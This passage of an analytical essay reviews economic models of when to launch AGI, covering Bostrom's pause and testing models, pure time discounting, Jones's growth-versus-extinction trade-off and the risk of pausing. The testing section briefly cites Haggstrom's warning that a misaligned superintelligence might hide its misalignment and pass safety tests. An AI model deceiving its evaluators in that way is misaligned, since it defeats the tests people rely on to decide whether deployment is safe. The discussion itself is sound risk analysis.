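If AGI is available today and the risk falls by 5% a year during the five-year stretch, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately at an initial risk of 1%. The best pause is about four months (0.3 years) at 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows down in the assumed schedule, so the advice to pause briefly comes mostly from Bostrom's guess that the fast progress will be brief. If researchers kept making rapid progress for three years, the best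 pause would presumably be about three years too. A 1.3-year pause only reduces a 50% risk to 26%, so launching at the model's best time would still carry about a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward as well, and sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, AGI is five years away, the current risk is 50%, and safety work in the meantime would reduce that risk by 5% a year. The best plan in the model is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule, because a year of safety work on the finished system achieves more than a year of work beforehand.

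The first half of that advice is much riskier than the second. In the model, all the danger from AI comes at launch, so a finished system can wait in the laboratory with no chance of escape or theft, and its owners can always resist deploying it. If the owners can't resist, racing to build the system uses up the safer years before it exists in exchange for a pause that may never happen. One LessWrong reader compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The case for a late pause doesn't depend on hurrying, since researchers would get the same burst of progress if AGI arrived later.

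### Testing before launch

With a fixed schedule, people choose a launch date in advance even though they may learn more during the pause. In Bostrom's testing model, they don't know the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, they test the system, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

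The average risk has fallen to 40% by the first test. Failing the test raises the estimate to 64%, and passing lowers it to 24%. Further tests can separate the very dangerous systems from the less dangerous but still worrying ones, but they can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks would pass 90% and 80% of the time.

Testing lets people launch early after a run of passes and keep working after a run of fails. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and progress is a steady 10% a year before it arrives. Testing then lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, AGI is already available, and testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both results are improvements by the model's standard, the second because people no longer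 wait through a long pause with a system that keeps passing.

The tests in the model provide weak evidence but do not systematically mislead. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, in which case the most dangerous systems could be the most likely to pass. Bostrom argues that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

### Making it safer to wait

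Better medicine, developed without superintelligence, could also reduce deaths during the wait. If it halved the annual hazard of death from 1/40, the best risk at which to launch would fall from 19% to 10%, and the wait, starting from a 50% risk, would grow from 9 to 15 years. If it cut the hazard to a tenth, people should wait 32 years and launch at a risk under 2%. If it lowered everyone's hazard to 1/1,400, launching would no longer lengthen anyone's life, so no risk would be worth taking for that purpose, though better quality of life could still justify some risk.

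Bostrom argues that people would have more reason to wait as soon as they could confidently expect a breakthrough in slowing ageing. If ageing were going to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people could expect to live that long. He also wrote on LessWrong that if humanity became "both individually and collectively safe", the interests of existing people would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

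He doesn't expect AI systems just short of AGI to bring this about quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse, through new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war. If the hazard doubled to 1/20, people now alive should launch after about four years, at a risk of 32%.

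Yudkowsky is more hopeful about the alternatives, pointing to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI built for medical research. He thinks the sick and dying probably have a better chance of survival if humanity backs off from building superintelligence. In his view, delay causes no additional deaths anyway, because "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime.

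Widespread brain preservation would change the calculation a good deal. If everyone who died while waiting had an even chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait would rise from 9 to about 17 years, and the launch risk would fall to 8%. Because so few people have signed up, this is more an argument for expanding preservation than an estimate of the harm waiting does today.

Yudkowsky's confidence in these alternatives depends partly on how dangerous he thinks the launch would be. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, people are better off with even a modest chance of better medicine. But if the risk is 20%, launching gives people an average of 1,120 years of life, which cancer vaccines could not match. Someone who accepts that lower risk can justify a long delay only with a real breakthrough against ageing or a concern for future generations.

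### How a pause can go wrong

Nobody controls the launch date in practice, although the models treat it as a choice. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move to covert programmes, less careful countries or the military. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to try again when it would help. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends, before people have had time to adapt to weaker systems. Enforcement might require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

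A LessWrong commenter answered the list point by point. The commenter argued that many of the items describe pauses that fail, because a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and wouldn't let work continue elsewhere. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship, and the commenter thinks large data centres are no harder to control. To the fear of economic decline, the commenter replied that the world prospered before it had advanced AI.

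That is a fair defence of a successful pause, but governments can only decide to attempt one. An attempt that doesn't make the launch safer only delays it. In the main example, with a 50% risk, a 9.4-year pause with no safety progress reduces the average from 700 years to 562. Committing to the full pause is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 40% chance of delivering the expected progress. A smaller chance is enough if people can end the pause early once they see that it isn't working.

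Bostrom's last worry is that a short moratorium turns into a permanent ban. The timing model wouldn't lead to one as long as the launch risk is falling, though another commenter suspected that if waiting three years is best under the model today, the same might be true next year. The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of progress brings that level closer. People may be less consistent, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. He adds that the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades left to live, so each new group would have its own reasons to delay the launch.

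The acceptable chance of a pause becoming permanent depends on the initial launch risk. If that risk is 50%, the best pause raises the average remaining lifespan from 700 years to 910, while a permanent ban leaves 40. For people who care only about their own lifespans, the pause is then worth attempting if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 24%. If the launch risk is 20%, waiting adds less than one year to an average of 1,120, so even a 0.1% chance of a permanent ban would be too much for them. For the civilisation in the example, the acceptable chance of permanence is 53% if the launch risk starts at 50%, and 19% if it starts at 20%. The commenter who answered Bostrom's list expects any realistic pause to end once there is a global consensus for ending it, but such a consensus might never come.

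Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to do more safety work. Such a pause needs no new enforcement regime and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, while his own model often recommends waiting more than a year. Competition may prevent even a short pause. In the standard economic theory of investment under uncertainty, someone who can delay a risky, irreversible step usually should. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, observes that the United States and China are accelerating instead, despite acknowledging that catastrophe is possible, and models their behaviour as a race to act first.

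A longer pause would therefore need governments, and involving them brings more of the dangers on Bostrom's list. He thinks a national moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strict worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

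## Discounting the future for its own sake

In most of the models so far, a year of life in the 25th century counts as much as one next year. Many economists give later welfare less weight, some purely because it is later. This pure time discounting is separate from the chance of dying first, which the hazard rate already covers. Even a small rate of it can lower the acceptable risk from 90% to 3%.

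Suppose a decision-maker discounts at a rate of d a year, so that welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−dt). At 3%, a year of life a century from now has about 5% of the weight of a year today, and one 500 years from now has less than a millionth. With a constant hazard h, year t then adds e^(−(h + d)t) to the total. The sum over all years is 1/(h + d) instead of 1/h, which means that discounting works exactly like an extra hazard. If h₀ is the hazard before a successful launch and h₁ the hazard after it, launching now is better than never launching if

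p < 1 − (h₁ + d)/(h₀ + d).

The next table applies this to people now alive and to the civilisation from the earlier example.

| Discount rate | Acceptable risk: people now alive | Acceptable risk: the civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 45% |
| 1% | 69% | 8% |
| 3% | 44% | 3% |
| 5% | 32% | 2% |

At a 3% annual discount rate, a person's 40 expected remaining years are worth 18 discounted years, and the 1,400 expected after a successful launch are worth only 33. That is still a big improvement for the person, because most people would otherwise die soon enough for the loss to matter even after discounting. Success makes the civilisation's expected lifespan ten times as long, but its discounted lifespan rises only from 32.3 to 33.2 years. Even a success that ended all risk of extinction would raise it only to 33.3, so the civilisation should never accept a launch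 risk above about 3%.

Discounting also gives little weight to an extinction that is certain but distant. Suppose humanity will last forever if the gamble succeeds, will die out in exactly T years if it doesn't take the gamble, and faces no other danger. The acceptable risk is e^(−dT), where d is the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, this is 5% if extinction is a century away, 0.25% if it is two centuries away and one in three million if it is 500 years away. The end of plant life on Earth, more than a billion years from now, has practically no weight. Someone who discounts at 3% therefore treats a baseline that ends in extinction as nearly safe, unless the end comes within a few generations.

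### When impatience favours an earlier launch

In Bostrom's timing model, where people can wait for a safer launch, discounting is one more reason for caution as long as life after success is no better than life now. If safety improves by 10% a year, the risk at the best time to launch falls from 19% without discounting to 15% at a 3% discount rate. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 11 years instead of nine.

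The effect reverses if life after success is much better. With q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after, and r for the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best time to launch comes when

p = [h₀ + d − (q₀/q₁)(h₁ + d)]/(h₀ + d + r).

The table gives the resulting risks, again with safety improving by 10% a year.

| | Risk at launch, no discounting | Risk at launch, 3% discounting |
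|---|---|---|
| People now alive, life no better | 19% | 15% |
| People now alive, life ten times as good | 19% | 32% |
| The civilisation, life no better | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| The civilisation, life ten times as good | 0.9% | 21% |

If life doesn't improve after the launch, a year spent waiting is as good as a year after it, so an impatient person loses little by waiting. If life would be ten times as good, each year of waiting delays a great improvement, and impatient people mind that delay most. Starting from a 50% risk, people now alive wait four years instead of nine, and the civilisation waits eight years instead of 38.

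When safety improves by 10% a year, discounting favours an earlier launch rather than a later one for people now alive if life after success is more than about 23% better. When safety improves by only 1% a year, life has to be more than about 3.4 times as good. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at a risk above 34%.

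These launches have less and less to do with escaping death. Even if nobody died and humanity faced no risk of extinction, under the formula, launching would still be worth a 20% risk of killing everyone, given a tenfold improvement and a 3% discount rate. Bostrom notes that it could be best to launch without an extremely long delay even if people stopped dying. The argument is then that a wonderful life is worth risking a good one for, and that it would be a pity to wait.

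Discounting the future raises the risk at launch only because it makes waiting less attractive. When the choice is to launch now or never, discounting instead lowers the risk worth accepting. With a tenfold improvement, people now alive should accept a risk of up to 99.7% without discounting and up to 94% at a 3% discount rate.

### Getting rich before the end

Higher quality of life could simply mean greater wealth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept for faster economic growth. In their baseline, people stay in charge, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and humanity never goes extinct. The alternative is to let AI take over the economy and the main decisions, which raises growth to between 5% and 40% a year but may kill everyone, immediately or later.

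Even though refusing is perfectly safe here, with enough discounting the planner would choose a future that is certain to end in extinction. Suppose growth under AI is 30% a year and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts certain extinction as long as it comes at least 42 years after the takeover. Extinction at 42 years would kill many of today's children in middle age. Without discounting, the planner would never accept certain extinction, however late, because the safe future has infinite value.

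Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept if survivors could then enjoy fast growth forever.

| Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years |
| 5% | 34% | 30 years |

A patient planner would accept an 80% risk of immediate extinction in exchange for endless growth but refuse 200 years of growth followed by certain extinction. A planner who discounts at 5% would do the reverse, because discounting gives less weight to whatever comes later. It makes the planner more cautious when the danger is immediate, since most of the reward comes later, and more reckless when the danger is delayed, since the extinction itself is discounted.

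Growiec and Prettner prefer a measure of welfare that approaches a ceiling as people get richer, because they think it better fits the evidence on attitudes to risk. At a 3% discount rate, the planner then accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away, and accepts an immediate risk of no more than 0.28%. They write that a more patient population would accept more immediate risk, but with this measure their figures mostly show the opposite. At a 0.2% discount rate, the acceptable risk is only 0.08%. This is probably because people would eventually get close to the ceiling even with slow growth. Fast growth mainly gets them there sooner, which matters more to impatient people.

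Discounting also affects how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. If each doubling of consumption still adds the same amount to welfare, a planner who discounts at 3% would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover. At 5%, the planner would give up 27%. So a planner can accept the gamble and still think it worth giving up a large share of consumption to make it safer.

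### Counting the same danger twice

Economists often use a discount rate that combines several reasons for giving less weight to the future. The usual formula, which goes back to the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, is

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the overall discount rate rather than the speed of safety progress. The rate of pure time discounting is δ, the growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Only δ corresponds to the d in the acceptable-risk formula. An extra dollar will do less for later generations if they are richer, but that is no reason to care less about whether they exist or die.

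Even δ can include more than impatience. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% a year. Mogensen explains in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022) that Stern rejects pure time discounting altogether and that his 0.1% stands for the annual risk of human extinction. Dasgupta (2006) contrasts Stern's rate with the one used by another climate economist, William Nordhaus, which started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years. Nordhaus later used 1.5%.

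Stern's rate of 0.1% is also the baseline hazard of the civilisation in the example. Someone who entered it as d would count the same extinction risk twice and get an acceptable risk of 45%, when the right answer on Stern's view is 90%. Leaving out the hazards and discounting both futures at 0.1% would be just as wrong. The two futures would then have the same value and no risk would be acceptable, because success can't reduce a danger built into a fixed discount rate. Bostrom avoids both mistakes by modelling mortality separately and using the discount rate only for impatience.

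Growiec and Prettner point out that if AI wouldn't change the risk of extinction from other causes, one can simply add that risk to the discount rate. If AI would reduce it, the gamble becomes more attractive. They aren't sure that it would, since AI might design deadly pathogens as well as vaccines. They also think the danger from a misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude larger than any other risk AI could remove.

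Measured discount rates raise a similar problem. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, compared with around 5% in typical models of whole economies. Using 33% as d would cut the acceptable risk for people now alive to 7%. But people may prefer a reward now partly because they might not live to collect it later, and the hazard rate already includes that risk.

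*The Paradox of Doom* is about how people respond when they realise that extinction is likelier than they thought. Let m be the chance that a person dies in a given period and M the chance that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person gives welfare in the next period a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), so both risks reduce the weight in the same way. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves also values welfare after their own death, because their descendants will benefit from it. If births just replace deaths, this person's weight is 1 − M. Extinction would kill their descendants too, so a higher M makes even this person more impatient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that warnings about extinction could make people less willing to invest in preventing it.

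Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk of extinction. The exception is large, because people who propose such measures usually claim that they would, and it also covers the AI gamble. Suppose the civilisation discounts at 3% and learns that its baseline hazard is 1% a year rather than 0.1%. If success would still cut the hazard to 0.01%, the acceptable risk rises from 3% to 25%. Adding the same 0.9 percentage points to the pure discount rate instead would lower it to about 2%. A higher hazard and greater impatience both raise the overall discount rate, but they have opposite effects on the acceptable risk. The paradox is more convincing for long-term projects that wouldn't make extinction less likely, though Growiec and Prettner derive it from a model and don't test whether people respond this way.

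### Does later welfare matter less?

Ramsey called pure time discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and most moral philosophers who have written about it since agree with him. John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian, also saw no grounds for it. Simon Caney argues that the time at which people live has no bearing on what they deserve or how pressing their needs are. Even a modest discount rate has an enormous effect over long periods. Mogensen calculates that discounting at 1.5% a year gives one person today the same weight as about 1,710 people 500 years from now, or about three million people 1,000 years from now.

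Economists have often replied that without discounting, people alive today would have to make absurd sacrifices, because any small benefit that lasts long enough could outweigh a huge cost now. Kenneth Arrow calculated that people would have to save at least two-thirds of their income, which he found unacceptable. The AI gamble is an even starker example. People usually reject discounting to protect future generations, but if the civilisation must choose now or never, rejecting it means accepting a 90% risk of killing everyone alive instead of a 3% risk. If the civilisation can wait, rejecting discounting means launching at a risk below 1%, a much smaller sacrifice.

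But an unwelcome conclusion doesn't show that later welfare matters less. Mogensen looks for a better reason in the special concern people have for their families. He cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status, so Caney's argument doesn't rule out caring more about some generations than others. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, so if we may favour close relatives over distant ones, we may give each later generation a little less weight.

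Derek Parfit had two objections to this idea. The first was that family ties make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because most of us would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger. The second was that any constant discount rate would eventually have us care less about our descendants than about strangers alive today, which Parfit thought we should never do. Mogensen accepts this and concludes that the rate has to decline over time. A society with a declining rate may make plans that its successors want to change, but he doesn't consider that irrational, because the successors are different people with children of their own.

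An obvious difficulty is that other people's descendants aren't our relatives. Mogensen suggests considering the choice from the perspective of everyone now alive, acting together. If two mothers can save two of three drowning people only by working together, they have most reason to save their own two children. This is so even though neither has any special reason to save the other's child. Similarly, all future people are descendants of humanity as a whole. He leaves open what sort of group "humanity as a whole" is and how it could have reasons of its own, which seems to me a significant gap.

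Even if the argument works, it supports only mild discounting. Mogensen thinks that favouring one of us over 1,710 strangers would take excessive clan loyalty, and he suggests that the weight of future people should never drop below 1/500. If the civilisation discounts at 3% a year until the weight reaches this floor, after about 207 years, its acceptable risk is 36%, compared with 3% if it discounts forever. With the floor, if success brought a billion safe years, the acceptable risk would be above 99.99%. Mogensen acknowledges that large future populations could still dominate decisions on his view, so it doesn't remove the worry about excessive sacrifice.

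There are possible grounds for discounting besides family ties. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also appeal to equality and to the fact that future people may never exist. But the hazard rate already includes the chance that extinction will prevent their existence, so a discount rate based on that chance would need the same care as Stern's to avoid counting it twice.

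The figures for people now alive depend on a different kind of discounting, in which people give less weight to the later years of their own lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) argues that if satisfying people's preferences is good, a person's wish to have good things sooner counts for something, even if it is irrational. That defence doesn't extend to later generations, because one person's impatience is no reason to give less weight to someone else's welfare.

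Another defence is that a person changes so much over time that less of them will be around to enjoy the distant future. This has some appeal when the future is 1,400 years long, but Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that its standard version supports only a kind of discounting that others could exploit. And if people may set their own discount rates, they will disagree about the gamble even when they agree on every fact. At a 60% risk of extinction, someone who doesn't discount would rather launch now than never, while someone who discounts at 3% would refuse.

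## Trading economic growth against extinction

Most of the gains weighed so far have been extra years of life. AI might also make people far richer, and the risk worth taking for that depends on how quickly extra money stops improving their lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. For the sake of faster growth, the planner in his model accepts a chance of extinction of either one in three or only a few percent, depending on one assumption about preferences.

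### How long to run the AI

In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that it runs and has a 1% or 2% chance of killing everyone in that year. Jones calls these two risks "completely made up". A planner decides in advance how many years to run the AI. The growth and danger from those years then arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level forever. If the AI never runs, consumption stays at today's level and there is no risk.

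Let c be consumption per person and u(c) the welfare of a year lived at that level, with death counting as zero. Let g be the growth from a year of AI and k the risk of extinction. Running the AI for one more year costs, on average, a share k of u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner should keep going until the two are equal, which happens when

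u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/k.

Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to the average American today. US policy conventionally values a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, and he takes annual consumption to be about $40,000. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as permanently losing 6% of consumption. A year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth a 1% risk. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to money, and the planner stops using AI once a 1% risk is as bad as losing 10% of consumption.

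How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, η in Ramsey's formula. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With a curvature of 2, the value falls to a quarter, and with 3, to an eighth. The table shows Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk, with today's consumption set to 1.

| Curvature | Welfare of a year, u(c) | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
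|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of life reaches 10. By comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With a curvature of 2, consumption has to grow only 57%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, all three planners leave the AI off, because that risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and the AI adds only 10%. But this result is sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which lowers that value to about 4.5 years of consumption. A 2% risk is then only as bad as losing 9% of consumption, and a planner with log utility would run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of roughly 10%.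 At a 1% yearly risk, the same planner would run it for 55 years, at a total risk of 42%.

### A ceiling on what money can buy

When curvature is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Suppose people could either stay at today's level of consumption or take a single gamble that offers infinite consumption forever but has a probability p of causing extinction. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 7 > 6, so the highest acceptable risk is about 14%. With a curvature of 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is about 8%. Jones doesn't report these two limits, but they follow from his calibration.

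His own figures for infinite consumption are lower and come from a second model, in which adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction and consumption grows by 2% a year without it. He discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, half for the chance that a person dies and half for impatience, less an allowance for births. If AI brings a "singularity", meaning immediate infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 7.1% with a curvature of 2 and 2.6% with a curvature of 3. These figures are about half the 14% limit and a third of the 8% limit, because ordinary growth would take people much of the way to the ceiling anyway.

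If AI instead brings 10% annual growth, the acceptable risks are 4.9% and 1.9%, so infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth.

Log utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and points to a large literature that assumes a curvature above 1, which bounds utility. Growiec and Prettner also favour a bound, but they warn that the models use the same number to describe how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and it isn't obvious that the two are linked.

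The ceiling is also uncertain, because it may rise over time. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, attributes this objection to Philip Trammell. New medicines and other products keep appearing, so unlimited wealth can buy a better life today than it could 1,000 years ago. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 12, infinite consumption would justify a risk of 50% rather than 14%. Jones's calibration is based on what Americans will pay for safety given what money can buy now, which is weak evidence about a world with very different things to buy.

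### Who gets the money

Poorer people are further from the ceiling. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American could accept a 29% risk for infinite consumption, compared with only 7% for someone who consumes twice as much as the average. For this reason, Jones expects poor countries to be more willing to gamble. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, he adds that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

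The model generously assumes that everyone gains equally. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that AI might displace and that can't buy the most valuable stakes in it, such as founders' shares. If these households are risk-averse enough, they would veto AI even when the winners gain enough to compensate them in full. They would have no reason to do so if they could buy those stakes. So a planner who looks only at average consumption may approve a gamble that most people would reject even if it carried no risk of extinction.

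### Growth that would come anyway

In Jones's simple model, the alternative to AI is no growth. Houlden adds 2% annual growth whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. If the planner has nearly log utility, AI brings 10% growth and the yearly risk is 1%, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the planner never switches it on.

Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI in two ways. A year of AI adds only 8% more than people would have gained without it, and extinction would destroy a richer future. With a utility curvature of 2 and a 5% discount rate, a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as permanently losing 8.8% of consumption, so the AI isn't worth using.

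Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming that AI brings 30% growth. The pause helps only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, delaying faster growth does more harm than the added safety does good, and the value of the future falls by around 0.4%.

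Even 10% growth may be too much to expect. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "weak links", or tasks not yet automated, hold back the economy. Software is about 2% of US output, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. His simulations give growth of 2.3% to 3% a year if automation continues as it has in the past, and 4.7% to 13% if every kind of automation improves as fast as computer chips have. In the simple model, with a yearly risk of 1%, AI is worth using only if it brings growth of more than 6%.

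Weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner. Jones notes that breaking one link can do great damage, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. If the risk of extinction came immediately but faster growth took 20 years, the acceptable risk in his second model, with a curvature of 2, would fall from 4.9% to 2.3%.

### Paying to lower the risk

A planner who would accept a 4.9% risk still has good reason to reduce a 1% risk. In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

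How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and safety spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable risk. Counting only the interests of people now alive, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5%.

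He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In about two-thirds it was at least 1%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of output at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

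Regulators have decades of practice valuing a life, but the effectiveness of safety spending is a guess. Jones assumed it could be anything from useless to almost completely effective, with every level equally likely. The result is good evidence that the stakes justify a lot of spending if it works, but not that anyone knows how to spend $310 billion a year usefully on AI safety.

### Longer lives are a different kind of gain

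Jones's low figures for curvatures of 2 and 3 apply only if AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. In his second model, people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI also halves that chance, the acceptable risk rises sharply.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
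|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI, while extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. The result is close to the earlier formula for discounted lifespans, which gives 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, with 1% impatience and mortality falling from 1% to 0.5%. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, halving mortality without faster growth would justify a 26% risk. Growth of 10% adds only three percentage points to that risk.

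Larger medical gains would justify accepting more risk. If AI cut the yearly chance of death to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would be about 50% at a curvature of 2 and 48% at a curvature of 3. Jones's curvature applies to consumption, not length of life, so apart from discounting, a person's second century counts as much as their first.

Greater patience raises the acceptable risk if AI extends life and lowers it if AI doesn't. Jones lowers the effective discount rate without AI from 2% to 0.55%, while still assuming that AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality. With a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. When AI doesn't extend life, the same change in the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future.

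The 91% partly reflects a larger population, as well as longer lives. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and his measure of welfare counts the additional people. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The acceptable risk in that case, without discounting, is 50%.

Houlden applies the same idea to the simple model. If the population grows while the AI is running, the planner can subtract the growth rate from the yearly risk. With a 1% yearly risk and 0.5% population growth, the effective risk is 0.5%. At a curvature of 2, this raises the total risk worth accepting from 4% to about 10%. If population growth matches the yearly risk, the planner never has a reason to stop.

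In slides from August 2025, Jones sums up the argument: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." The cause may not matter to an individual, but cancer doesn't kill everyone at once. Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple one, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see a difference, which could justify accepting less risk.

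### When refusing is dangerous too

In Jones's simple model, refusing AI carries no risk of extinction. In the second model, individuals die whether or not AI arrives, but humanity is safe from extinction without it. Neither model therefore includes the claim that humanity would eventually go extinct even without AI.

Adding a constant risk of extinction from other causes makes little difference if AI does not affect that risk, because it acts like a higher discount rate. Houlden notes that the discount rate cancels out in the simple model, so the planner runs the AI for exactly as long as before.

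The next table applies Jones's second model to the civilisation from the earlier example. The civilisation's baseline hazard is 0.1% a year, and success may or may not cut it to 0.01%. AI brings 10% growth and doesn't change individual mortality, and the curvature is 2.

| Extinction hazard from other causes | Acceptable risk, Jones's 2% discounting | Acceptable risk, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
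| None | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.1% a year, with or without AI | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% a year, cut to 0.01% by AI | 9.1% | 90% |

The right-hand column describes a planner who counts all generations equally and expects a constant population. If humanity is safe without AI, this planner would not accept any risk of extinction for faster growth, because an endless future is at stake and people will eventually approach the ceiling on welfare anyway. If humanity faces a constant danger that AI can't reduce, the planner accepts a 0.5% risk. The figure reaches 90% only when AI makes humanity much safer. Almost none of that comes from growth, since the same reduction in danger would justify a 90% risk even if nobody became richer.

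Conversely, if AI raised the hazard from other causes by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11% a year, a planner who doesn't discount would refuse it even if adopting it carried no immediate risk.

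## A civilisation already at risk from its own technology

Jones's planner can keep humanity safe from extinction by refusing AI. But a society that already has nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses runs some risk of destroying itself every year, whatever it decides about the next invention. Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled such a society and warned that even a short period of stagnation could deprive humanity of much of its future. In later versions, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell are more careful about when faster technological progress helps.

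### Time spent in danger

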